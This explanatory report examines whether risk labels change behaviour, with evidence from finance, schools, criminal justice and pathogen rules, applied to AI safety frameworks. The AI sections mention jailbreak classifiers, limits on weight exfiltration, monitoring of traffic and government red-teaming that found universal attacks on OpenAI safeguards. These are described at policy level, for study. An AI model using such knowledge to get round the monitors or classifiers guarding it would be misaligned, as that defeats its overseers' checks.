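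Traders can look up the first four but have to estimate the volatility. They can also enter the option's market price and solve the formula for volatility. If the formula is right, options on one share with the same end date should all give the same volatility, whether their fixed price is $45, $50 or $55.

*Constructing a market, performing theory*, a history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange by MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, argues that option pricing theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it for arbitrage (profiting from price differences), rather than because it discovered existing price patterns. If the formula valued an option at $4 and it sold for $3, traders would buy it, pushing the price towards $4. The theory's fit was not permanent. It seemed to last at least until the stock market crash of 1987, after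 which investors updated their models, according to Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, a blog post that draws on MacKenzie and Millo.

This claim has weak and extreme versions. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that people produce every economic practice together, so in a weak sense they "perform" all of it. An options exchange could not carry on without people, whereas a comet could. The weak version is true but not very interesting. MacKenzie rejects the extreme version, which he calls the "crude claim", that any arbitrary formula would have worked if people with enough authority had proposed it.

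Both extremes exist for AI labels too. No model would be classed as High if OpenAI's staff stopped applying the class, but that doesn't show how the class affects the staff. At the other extreme, OpenAI couldn't get its staff to keep treating a spell-checker as Critical just by announcing that it was.

Safety frameworks divide danger into steps, while test scores may rise smoothly. The version of the theory worth testing lies in between, and predicts that if developers, insurers and customers organise safeguards and contracts around those steps, safeguard work should increasingly come in steps too. In the invented example, the jump in work at a score of 60 might grow from 5 staff-weeks in the first year to 26 a few years later. If the jump appeared at full size on the first day, a written rule would explain it without this theory. If work kept rising smoothly with the score, the theory would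 be wrong about developers.

### When a company labels its own model

A court convicts a defendant, a doctor diagnoses a patient and a magazine ranks a law school. In each case, someone other than the person or school being labeled has the authority to decide the label. OpenAI, however, wrote the definition of the High label, applies it to its own models and can rewrite it.

This means a decision can cause a label, a possibility the invented example left out. A company may decide to restrict access to a model, perhaps because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, and then choose the label that best justifies the restriction. The order of public announcements would not reveal this, since the company could have made the decision privately weeks earlier.

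But OpenAI's engineers and sales staff have to work with whatever the Safety Advisory Group determines, so the label comes to them from outside, much like a form that another department designed. Bowker and Star's theory therefore applies to AI almost unchanged, because it only requires the people who handle the categorized thing to react, not the thing itself. Commensuration applies for the same reason.

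Becker's theory applies only if there is an audience that can act without the developer's permission. Customers, journalists and legislators can all do that, but they mostly learn about the label from the developer, which gives it some control over their reaction. The developer has less control over the EU's class, which it does not assign.

The EU's class also fits Hacking's theory. The AI Act classifies models but places the resulting duties on their developers, so in practice it creates a class of companies, which can respond to being in it. When a company uses its own labels, the loop is shorter because the company reacting to the definition can also change it.

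MacKenzie's theory applies only when many people use the same tool, as options traders did. A label that only one company uses is therefore unlikely to reshape a market, but a legal class or a shared industry standard might. Zuckerman's theory has the weakest case because it depends on independent critics whom buyers follow, and because the evidence for it was already in doubt.

In one respect, a company's own risk label may constrain it more than an outsider's would. The company can dismiss an outsider's warning as a misunderstanding, but it cannot easily do that with a warning it published itself.

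### Labels as summaries

A sceptic can accept that all of these mechanisms work in general and still doubt that they matter to AI developers. The people who decide on safeguards often see the test results before anyone assigns a label. If the results alarm them, they will act, and the label "High" only summarises what they already know. The underlying question is how far valuations come from social construction and how far objective constraints determine them, which Zuckerman (2011) lists among the main puzzles in research on how people value things in *Construction, Concentration, and (Dis)Continuities in Social Valuations*.

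Apparent label effects can come from the quality the label is meant to measure. Strong applicants may choose a highly ranked law school because it teaches well. A firm that few analysts in its industry cover may really be worth less because of its odd mix of businesses. Developers may protect models labeled High more heavily because those models can do more damage.

OpenAI's rule that staff should start on safeguards before a formal determination gives the sceptic some support, because staff seem to be responding to evidence. But they might also start early because they expect the label and the duties that come with it, so the timing alone doesn't show which view is right.

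The two views differ more clearly in what they predict about models within a class. A label contains less information than the scores behind it. In the invented example, models that score 60 and 90 get the same label, while models that score 59 and 60 get different ones. If staff had the scores and used the label only as a summary, they would have no reason to rely on it. They would treat the model at 90 more strictly than the one at 60, and the models at 59 and 60 almost identically. If they instead treated all labelled models alike and made a sharp distinction at 60, the label itself would be affecting their decisions, independently of the scores.

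The sceptic's view is most plausible for specialists who already have the full results and have no rule to follow. A label that accurately summarises the results can still change the decision of a board member who has only the label, and that counts as a label effect.

The table gives each view's prediction for a developer whose model gains a label while its test results stay the same.

| Theory | Mechanism | Predicted conduct |
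|---|---|---|
| Bowker and Star | Forms and routines carry the category | Staff follow the label's procedures, even after the evidence for it weakens |
| Becker | Others treat the labelled differently | The developer delays or restricts the model because it expects a wary reception |
| Hacking | Those who know of the class respond and so alter it | The developer redesigns later models or seeks a new definition |
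| Espeland and Sauder | A common scale directs attention; beliefs can fulfil themselves | Staff and money move to fields that have labels |
| Zuckerman | Audiences penalise what they cannot place | The developer adopts labels that buyers recognise |
| MacKenzie | Using a theory makes practice resemble it | Safeguard work increasingly rises in steps that match the labels |
| Labels as summaries | The label repeats what insiders know | Insiders follow the scores, with no jump at the threshold |

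## What happened in other fields when the label changed and the measured quantity did not?

In finance, education and criminal justice, researchers have found cases where a label changed while the thing it described stayed the same or nearly the same. The best of these studies cover hundreds or thousands of labelled firms or people, more than any study of AI developers could. They also give some idea of whether the label had its effect by providing information, triggering a rule, or acting as a social mark.

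### When chance or an unrelated rule moves the label

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies limit how far a company's grade can exceed that of its home government, a policy called the sovereign ceiling. Suppose a country and its largest phone company are both rated A, while a cement maker there has the next grade down, A−. If the agency lowers the country to A−, it normally has to lower the phone company too, but the cement maker can keep its rating. Both firms face the same troubled economy, so if the phone company then cuts back more than the cement maker, the lost grade is a likely reason.

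*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) uses this policy to study how a downgrade affects a firm. According to Gillum's (2017) digest of the paper, firms rated at or slightly above their government were more likely to be downgraded when it was. These firms cut investment and borrowing more than firms below the ceiling did, and the interest investors demanded on their bonds rose more.

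The effect reached the firms through their lenders. Some lenders may have taken the lower grade as news about the firm, which would be the information channel. Others, such as funds whose rules forbid them to hold bonds below a certain grade, may have had to avoid or sell the bonds regardless. A rise in borrowing costs fits both explanations.

The main weakness is that firms at the ceiling have some of the highest ratings in their country, so they probably differ from lower-rated firms in size and in how much they depend on the state. A government in trouble might also raise taxes on its strongest companies, in which case their real prospects would have worsened along with their ratings. The ceiling itself began as a response to a real risk. According to the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Sovereign Risk Ceilings* (2026), it emerged in the 1980s and 1990s, when government defaults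 in emerging markets often came with wide economic disruption. The ceiling still effectively caps the ratings of domestic borrowers.

School tests come closer to separating a label from the measured quantity. In Massachusetts, two pupils could get almost the same score in mathematics and receive different labels. The state reported results on a scale from 200 to 280, with a new label every 20 points: Warning (or Failing) at the bottom, then Needs Improvement from 220, Proficient from 240 and Advanced from 260. Each pupil's report included the score, its margin of error and the label. Since the score determined the label, the label added no information.

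Papay, Murnane and Willett (2011), in *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions*, compared pupils who scored just above and just below the cut-offs between labels on a state test, to find out whether the labels affected who went to college. They chose cut-offs where the state treated pupils on both sides alike, and colleges never saw the labels. The one exception was a scholarship that some pupils could win by reaching Advanced in tenth grade, so the sample excluded pupils whose eligibility depended on that cut-off. The sample was pupils from low-income families in 22 urban school districts who took the test in eighth or tenth grade between 2003 and 2007. The state set the cut-offs after the test, so it would have been very hard for pupils to aim for a score just above one.

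For tenth-graders at the line between Proficient and Advanced, getting the better label raised the chance of enrolling in college by 5.1 percentage points. Fewer than 60% of pupils near that line enrolled, so the effect is fairly large for a change of label. For eighth-graders at the bottom of the scale, getting Needs Improvement instead of Warning raised the chance by 2.1 points, just short of statistical significance. The other three comparisons, two at the Proficient line and one at the eighth-grade Advanced line, showed no effect.

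The labels mostly affected pupils who had said just before the test that they did not plan to attend a four-year college. Among tenth-graders in this group, the Advanced label raised college enrolment from about 39% to 49%. Pupils who already planned to attend did not react. There were also signs that a label mattered more when it was new information. In eighth grade, a Warning seemed to make no difference to pupils whose previous result had also been a Warning, but it discouraged those who had done better before.

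The label seems to have worked mainly by informing pupils, even though they already had the full information. Papay and colleagues suggest that pupils used the label as a shortcut through a complicated report. They also think words like "Advanced" and "Warning" may have stirred emotions, an effect closer to that of a social mark. Parents and teachers could have reacted to the labels too, but these reactions probably don't explain the whole effect, because teachers were unlikely to know which pupils had no college plans.

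These results are less solid than they look. Only one of the five main comparisons, the 5.1-point effect, was significant at the 5% level. If no label had any effect, five independent comparisons would still produce at least one such result about 23% of the time. The result for tenth-graders without college plans is stronger (p = 0.010), but it comes from a subgroup. The peer-reviewed version, *The Impact of Test Score Labels on Human-Capital Investment Decisions* (2016), again reports persistent effects. But in Michigan, a similar comparison of eleventh-graders near the cut-offs for the highest and lowest labels gave no evidence of a large effect on what they did after school.

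### When somebody chooses who gets the label

Florida judges can sentence someone to probation for a felony without formally declaring them guilty, which lets the person avoid the label "convicted felon" for that offence. Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues (2007), in *Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism*, compared the later convictions of 95,919 men and women on probation, some with the label and some without. Those with the label were more likely to be convicted again.

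Either legal restrictions or social stigma could explain why people labeled felons were more likely to re-offend. Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend* reports that judges had withheld the label in about half of such cases in recent years. People who avoided the label kept their civil rights and could look for work without it getting in their way. The others lost some opportunities by law and some because of how employers felt about felons, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

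A larger problem is that the judges decided who got the label. In a hypothetical group of 200 people on probation, half are high-risk, with a 30% chance of reoffending, and the other half have a 10% chance. If judges label 70 of the high-risk people and 30 of the others, 24% of the labelled group and 16% of the unlabelled group will reoffend, even if the label has no effect. Researchers can adjust for anything in the court records, such as earlier convictions, but not for what a judge noticed in the courtroom and did not write down.

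Ratings of companies raise the same problem. KLD Research & Analytics was one of the first agencies to rate firms on their social and environmental conduct, for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected poor environmental ratings to lead firms to improve, especially those that could do so cheaply or had more to gain. They found that firms with poor ratings later improved more than other firms. KLD could not order firms to do anything, so they were probably responding to the prospect of investors and the public thinking worse of them.

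Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* that KLD's "concern" ratings were fairly good summaries of a firm's past environmental performance. Firms with poor ratings were therefore often heavier polluters to begin with and had more room to improve.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study with the opposite result. The study examined how companies responded to KLD's earliest ratings in the early 1990s and found that those rated favourably then performed worse. Managers may have taken a good label as a sign that they had done enough.

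Firms could improve after poor ratings and decline after good ones even if the ratings had no effect, because a firm rated after an unusually bad or good year will probably move back toward its usual performance the next year anyway. To rule this out, researchers need to compare rated firms with similar unrated ones. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* describes such a comparison, in which Sharkey and Bromley tracked the yearly toxic emissions, in pounds, of firms that KLD added to its list between 2001 and 2004 and of firms that remained unrated. Firms responded to being rated, whatever the rating was. If that is right, some of the effect came from being watched, and a comparison of well-rated firms with badly rated ones would miss it.

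### When duties come with the label

Florida grades its public schools from A to F. When the state changed its formula in 2002, some schools received an F that they would have avoided under the old formula. *Feeling the Florida Heat?* (Rouse, Hannaway and colleagues, 2007) combined a five-year survey of the state's public schools with pupil performance records. It found that schools under pressure changed how they taught, and that these changes probably accounted for a significant part of the gains in test scores. The published version makes a slightly weaker claim, that the changes "can explain a portion" of the gains.

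An F could bring a Florida school public embarrassment, which is a social penalty, along with a formal one, the threat of vouchers that let pupils take public money to a private school. Figlio and Rouse, in *Do Accountability and Voucher Threats Improve Low-Performing Schools?*, examined pupils' results in some Florida districts after the first year of the reform. Their initial estimates matched the state's claim of large improvements, but they concluded that much of the apparent effect might have had other causes. They estimated a small relative improvement in reading.

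The outcome is also hard to interpret because the schools had an interest in raising the scores that determined their grade. A review of the working paper for the National Education Policy Center points out that high-stakes grading often leads schools to teach to the test, narrow the curriculum or cheat. The survey helps because it gives evidence about what schools did, separately from their scores, although it relies on schools to describe their own conduct accurately.

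The closest case to a label for dangerous AI capabilities is the American list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces the list to 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, a man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. No law then prevented him from acquiring them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. From 1997, any laboratory that sent or received a listed agent had to register with the government.

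In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to several addresses in the United States, causing 22 cases and five deaths. Congress then passed two laws that added many more duties for laboratories, including registering if they merely possessed a listed agent. They also had to submit the names and fingerprints of everyone who needed access, and the government checked each person. By the end of 2012 it had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities.

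The anthrax bacterium was on the list before and after these laws, and it was as dangerous in 2003 as in 2000. The laws changed the duties attached to the label, so this study isolates the rule channel almost completely.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, counted American-funded research papers on anthrax and Ebola and, for comparison, papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that was not on the list. The last column of the table is derived from the two before it.

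| Organism | On the list | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on the listed agents had become two to five times as expensive. But the cost of a paper on the unlisted bacterium also rose by about half. If costs for the listed agents would have risen by the same proportion without the new laws, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and about 1.5 for Ebola.

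Researchers' accounts make it believable that the label affected their work through the rules attached to it, whether or not they thought anthrax had become more dangerous. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that some scientists said their work took twice as long because of the paperwork, and that research money was going to guards, walls and security cameras. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, recalled that it took her about a month in 1998 to get clearance for the most secure type of laboratory. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months to start training in the next most secure type. In a survey from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of researchers on select agents said they had used research funds to pay for required security upgrades.

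Even so, the new rules can't explain the whole increase. Morse notes that Dias and colleagues did not account for the kind of research the money paid for. Experiments on animals in high-security laboratories are expensive, and universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding for the field grew after the attacks, and the new money may have produced fewer papers per dollar than the old. A single unlisted bacterium is also weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

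The label did not drive scientists away from the field as a whole. The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly after the laws took effect, and Dias and colleagues found an influx of new researchers even after allowing for the extra funding, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Other claims of harm have less support. Some scientists suggested that curators had destroyed collections of microbes to avoid registering them, but Morse points out that nobody knows how many collections were disappearing anyway for lack of money.

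The agents on the list vary greatly in how much disease they cause and how easily someone could turn them into weapons. Yet a 2005 rule applied the same controls to all of them, and a government advisory board complained that this made legitimate work on the less dangerous ones difficult. So for some years a laboratory's duties depended on the label and hardly at all on how dangerous its particular agent was. Officials corrected this by adding a second label. In 2010, President Obama ordered them to single out the worst agents as "Tier 1", and a federal panel chose 13. According to *Trimming tiers*, laboratories that hold these must add physical barriers and intrusion detection and restrict access outside business hours.

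The World Health Organization publishes a list of bacteria for which new antibiotics are most urgently needed, but the list imposes no duties. *The WHO's critical bacteria list* (2025) counts papers on three listed and three unlisted bacteria in the five years before and after the list was issued. The numbers rose for all six, so the increase for the listed bacteria is not by itself evidence that the list had an effect.

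### What carries over to AI developers

The finding about rules applies best to AI. A laboratory's costs rose because it had to hire guards and fill in forms, whatever its scientists thought of the risk. If an AI developer's framework requires access controls for models labeled "High", the developer's engineers will have similar work to do, and a borderline model may get the same controls as one far above the threshold.

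But Congress imposed the duties on laboratories, and federal officials can inspect the laboratories. The pathogen study is therefore a better guide to the EU's class of models with systemic risk than to a label that a company defines and applies itself, such as OpenAI's "Critical". Company labels under California's law fall in between, because the state can fine large developers for not following their own frameworks. Even for the EU's class, the figure of 3.7 is weak evidence of the likely size of an effect, because it depends on what guards and background checks cost in American biology laboratories, and running an AI model in a secure data centre involves different expenses.

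In the school study, some Massachusetts pupils apparently reacted to the label even though they had their scores. This is some evidence against the sceptic's argument that people who already have the scores will have no use for the label. An AI company's testers understand their results much better than a 15-year-old understands a statistical report, but its board members and sales staff are probably more like the pupils. A company that has committed to a release date may respond as little to the label as a pupil who had already decided on college, while an undecided company could respond more. If labels matter mostly because they tell people something new, a developer's first "High" model should get a stronger reaction than its fifth.

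Firms that lost their credit rating cut investment because lenders charged them more. How far the findings about social marks apply to AI labels depends on whether customers, insurers or investors would impose a similar cost on the developer.

The quality of the evidence also depends on who assigns the label. The credit rating and school studies are persuasive because companies were downgraded mostly for reasons related to their governments, and pupils couldn't choose which side of the cutoff they fell on. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is more like the Florida judges, because it considers more than the scores. Unlike the judges, who didn't supervise probation, it also recommends the safeguards that follow. A simple comparison of labelled and unlabelled AI models would have the main weakness of the felon study, with only a tiny fraction of its sample.

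The studies of company ratings suggest two ways that comparing a company's labelled and unlabelled models could mislead. If being rated at all changes conduct, a safety framework may lead a developer to take more care with every model it tests, including those that never get a label, and the comparison would miss that effect. A developer may also relax when a model stays below the threshold, as favourably rated firms seem to have done. The gap between the two groups would then be real, but part of it would come from weaker safeguards on the unlabelled models.

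The small number of AI models would also make a label's effect hard to detect. Suppose developers add an extra safeguard to 55% of unlabelled models and the label raises that to 60%, an effect about as large as the one on tenth-graders in Massachusetts. Even if labels were assigned at random, a researcher would need about 1,500 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. With 10 models in each group, the researcher could reliably detect only a difference of more than about 50 percentage points. A label might have an effect that large if it forced developers to adopt a safeguard they would otherwise have skipped, but almost certainly not if it only slightly influenced people's judgement, as "Advanced" did.

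## What did developers do when they labelled a model as a precaution?

Between May and July 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent under stricter labels without having shown that the models needed them. Two cases are far too few for statistics, but each model can be compared with one from the same developer that did not get the stricter label. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and kept it at the lower standard. OpenAI had released o3 three months before ChatGPT agent and had not labelled it High in biology, although the two models had similar scores on many tests.

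### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic chose the stricter ASL-3 standard for Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2 but had improved on tests that stand in for work on biological weapons. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if the need was still unproven. It wanted them ready before its policy required them, and it expected to need practice in running and improving them.

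In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. On average, the control group scored 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divides each group's score by the control group's and calls the result "uplift", which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

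Anthropic also ran several sets of questions and two long virology tasks, which test whether a model can work through the steps of obtaining a virus.

| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | Up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out ASL-3; above 0.80 rules it in | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
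| Virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts, out of 33 | 27 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Creative biology questions | No clear threshold | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Anthropic did not base the labels on these thresholds alone. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range in the planning trial, but Anthropic judged its result of 2.53 too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. Sonnet 4 fell between the two thresholds on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's rules require more evaluation, but Anthropic still concluded that it was below ASL-3. The specialists' impressions were consistent with the labels. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter.

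The caution about Opus 4 makes sense because the trial was so small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift for Opus 4 would have been about 2.9, above the limit of 2.8. The control group would have had to average 15% for Sonnet 4 to reach that limit.

So the two models differed in capability as well as in label. Let O be the capability of Opus 4 and S the capability of Sonnet 4. In the notation used earlier, the difference in how Anthropic treated them is

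D(O, 1) − D(S, 0) = [D(O, 1) − D(O, 0)] + [D(O, 0) − D(S, 0)]

The first bracket is the label effect for Opus 4, and the second is the extra protection Anthropic would have given its stronger model even without the label. Outsiders can see only the total on the left. The second bracket could be large, because Opus 4 did much better than Sonnet 4 on the tests closest to making a weapon. The gap between the models' capabilities may be a little smaller than it looks, though, because the planning trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released.

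### What the ASL-3 label brought

To build the classifiers for Opus 4, Anthropic wrote a document that sorts uses of the model into prohibited, clearly permissible and in between. It used this to generate artificial requests and answers of each kind, then trained language models on them to block the harmful ones. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past all of a model's protections. Anthropic focused on these because someone making a weapon would need help with many steps over a long period.

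The classifiers use a moderate amount of extra computing power. They also sometimes block legitimate questions, so Anthropic lets organisations it has vetted apply for exemptions.

The limit on outbound data relies on the large size of the model's weights. Suppose the weights took up one terabyte and data could leave the secure systems at only 10 megabits per second. A thief would need more than nine days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary. The more than 100 new controls also include blocking unapproved software on employees' devices and requiring extra review of changes to sensitive code.

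Many of these security controls protect the whole company. Blocking malware on company laptops, for example, protects Sonnet 4's weights as well as Opus 4's. Comparing the two models' security would therefore show little difference even if the label on Opus 4 had caused Anthropic to adopt every control. The classifiers are easier to attribute to the label, because Anthropic can switch them on for one model and not another.

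Anthropic had begun building the protections long before it labelled Opus 4. In October 2024, it wrote that its teams were already developing classifiers for ASL-3 and that many of the planned security measures were in place. Before the launch, it paid outside researchers to attack the new classifiers while they were guarding Sonnet 3.7. The label on Opus 4 therefore can't be why Anthropic started building classifiers. The label may have affected which model got them, and the early decision to launch under ASL-3 gave the teams a date to work towards.

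The labelling system as a whole may have had a larger effect than this one label. Anthropic's policy had said that models past a certain threshold would need ASL-3 protections, and the company planned for that. The policy also anticipated that 5–10% of employees would need to work on security, and by the launch 5.2% worked in security or related roles. Being so close to the bottom of the range, this figure is consistent with the written rule having influenced hiring, but it doesn't show how many of these people Anthropic would have hired anyway.

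### The missing verdict on Opus 4

Anthropic had said it could return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing allowed it. Its public log of policy changes and related decisions, last updated in May 2026, has no entry on the result of that testing or the removal of any ASL-3 label. Anthropic could have published the result elsewhere, such as in a later risk report, but no developer appears to have publicly withdrawn a precautionary label.

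The closest thing to a follow-up came in August 2025 with Claude Opus 4.1, a slightly improved model. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* still describes ASL-3 as a precautionary measure for both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 on the first virology task and 0.67 on the second, compared with 0.84 and 0.72 for Opus 4 in the same comparison. These results did not establish whether either model had crossed the threshold.

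Anthropic also changed what it tested. Because Opus 4.1 already had ASL-3 protections, Anthropic concentrated on ruling out the next level, ASL-4. It ran no trials with human participants or sessions with expert testers, although these had provided some of the most important evidence on Opus 4. If Opus 4.1 had been at ASL-2, Anthropic's policy would have required the company to show that the model was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold.

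This is fairly good evidence of a label effect on testing rather than on safeguards. Opus 4.1 was about as capable as its predecessor, and Anthropic gave the protections already in place as its reason for the new focus. But the new model was only a small improvement, which gave Anthropic another reason to test less. The biological tests Anthropic listed for the later and more capable Claude Opus 4.5 fit the same pattern. They include a human uplift trial, but it was designed for ASL-4.

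A precautionary label can become hard to remove, even if nobody decides to keep it permanently. The developer would have to run new trials to settle whether an ageing model had ever needed the label, and would gain some computing power and fewer wrongly blocked questions. Its newer models are more capable, so it needs the protections anyway. Anthropic, for example, deployed Claude Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3, as it had Sonnet 4.5.

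The Opus 4 case doesn't test Bowker and Star's prediction that a label's procedures outlast the evidence for it, because the evidence never clearly weakened. Anthropic has been willing to give a new model the lower label. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that the company placed this small model at ASL-2 because testing had found only limited risks from weapons, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 stayed at ASL-3. But Haiku 4.5 never had the higher label, so its placement doesn't show whether Anthropic would remove that label from a model that already had it.

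### ChatGPT agent and o3

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It belongs to the same family as o3 but can also control a web browser, run code and work with a user's files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that recent improvements each looked minor but could together take a model over the threshold.

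OpenAI published many of the results as comparisons with thresholds or with human experts.

| | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Label in biology and chemistry | Not High | High, as a precaution |
| Questions on the five stages of making a biological weapon | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting (average human score 40%) | Above 40% | Above 40%, no higher than earlier models |
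| Questions on faulty laboratory protocols (median expert 42%) | Below 42% | Below 42%, but the highest of the models tested |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% |
| Ten literature-search questions that o3 usually fails | 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct |
| Safeguards for biology | Refusal training; a monitor for biological and chemical requests | New refusal training; two-stage monitoring of all traffic; account bans; rewards for reporting jailbreaks |

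The argument for a label effect is that OpenAI treated these two models differently even though their scores were similar. Of the 2025 AI cases, this is the closest to a threshold comparison, because OpenAI considered the steps between its models small.

However, the safeguards differed less than one might expect from the labels. OpenAI had already put a monitor for biological and chemical threats on o3 when it released the model in April 2025, without rating it High. For ChatGPT agent, it built a more elaborate system. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology. If so, a reasoning model classifies the biological content and determines whether the user may see it. On a deliberately difficult test, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless.

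OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse more. On difficult prompts from specialists, the agent then gave unsafe answers 12% of the time, compared with 22% for o4-mini, a smaller model released with o3. On prompts resembling risky real-world use, the rates were 3% and 10%. OpenAI did not publish the same comparison for o3, the model most similar to the agent, so the improvement over o3 could be larger or smaller.

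The scores may also hide a real difference in ability. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the agent, found it better than o3 on tasks that benefit much from gathering and comparing many sources, and roughly level with o3 on other tasks. It considered some of the new abilities particularly useful to someone with bad intentions, such as finding obscure publications better than earlier models could and handling a request with many parts in a single conversation.

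SecureBio's results are too limited to show how large this difference was. It chose the ten literature-search questions partly because o3 usually got them wrong, which favours any model with different strengths. If the agent had o3's success rate and all ten questions were equally hard, it would still get at least four right about 5% of the time. On another set of 15 hard virology questions, also chosen because o3 usually fails them, the agent failed too. During the testing, the agent began to answer after a single short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches, and its scores on two other sets of questions fell below o3's. The tests could therefore have underestimated what the agent can do at its best.

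OpenAI's test conditions also affected the scores it recorded. o3 had earlier scored 43% on the questions about faulty laboratory protocols, slightly above the median expert. After OpenAI did further work to stop models from finding the answers online, o3's score fell below the median. The old score would make o3 seem closer to the High threshold than the new one, although the model was the same.

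The safeguards that come with a label can make capability harder to measure. OpenAI gave people without training in biology two quizzes about producing dangerous biological agents. They averaged 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it on the quiz about abrin, a plant poison, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the anthrax quiz. But the version they used had safeguards, so the small differences could mean either that the model had little useful knowledge or that the safeguards worked.

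New tools give OpenAI a reason to add safeguards even without a label. In the same release, OpenAI made the agent ask for confirmation before important actions such as purchases, restricted its network access when running code, and switched off its memory of past conversations. These measures mainly address mistakes and malicious instructions hidden on web pages, and no High label required them. Counting all of the agent's new safeguards as effects of its biology label would therefore overstate the label's effect.

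OpenAI also found minimal differences between the agent and o3 in cybersecurity, and it labelled neither of them High there. The agent got a package of dedicated safeguards for biology but no similar package for cybersecurity. Its tools and commercial importance can't explain this difference, since the product is the same in both cases. But the earlier models had been near the High threshold in biology and below it in cybersecurity, so OpenAI had more reason to worry about biology whether or not it used labels.

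OpenAI had also begun preparing safeguards before it applied the label. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, first tested an earlier version of them on o3. Over four rounds of testing, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before release. The company had also announced in June 2025 that it was stepping up its work on biological risks. So OpenAI may have labelled the agent High partly because the safeguards were ready. If so, comparing the agent with o3 would overstate the label's effect, because it would count work that helped lead to the label as a result of it.

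OpenAI's staff have publicly explained their precautions by citing the risk rather than the label. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes Boaz Barak, a member of the technical staff, who said he couldn't be sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". That supports the sceptic's view that insiders respond to evidence and use labels to summarise it. But people explaining a decision in public have good reason to mention danger rather than compliance with a rule, so the statement is weak evidence of what motivated OpenAI.

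The label reached readers with less uncertainty than OpenAI had expressed. In its full headline, *Fortune* warned that the agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development", which OpenAI had not established. Nolan explains further down in the article that the classification was precautionary. Developers who expect this kind of coverage might hesitate to apply a precautionary label, or add visible safeguards when they do.

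### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and GPT-5

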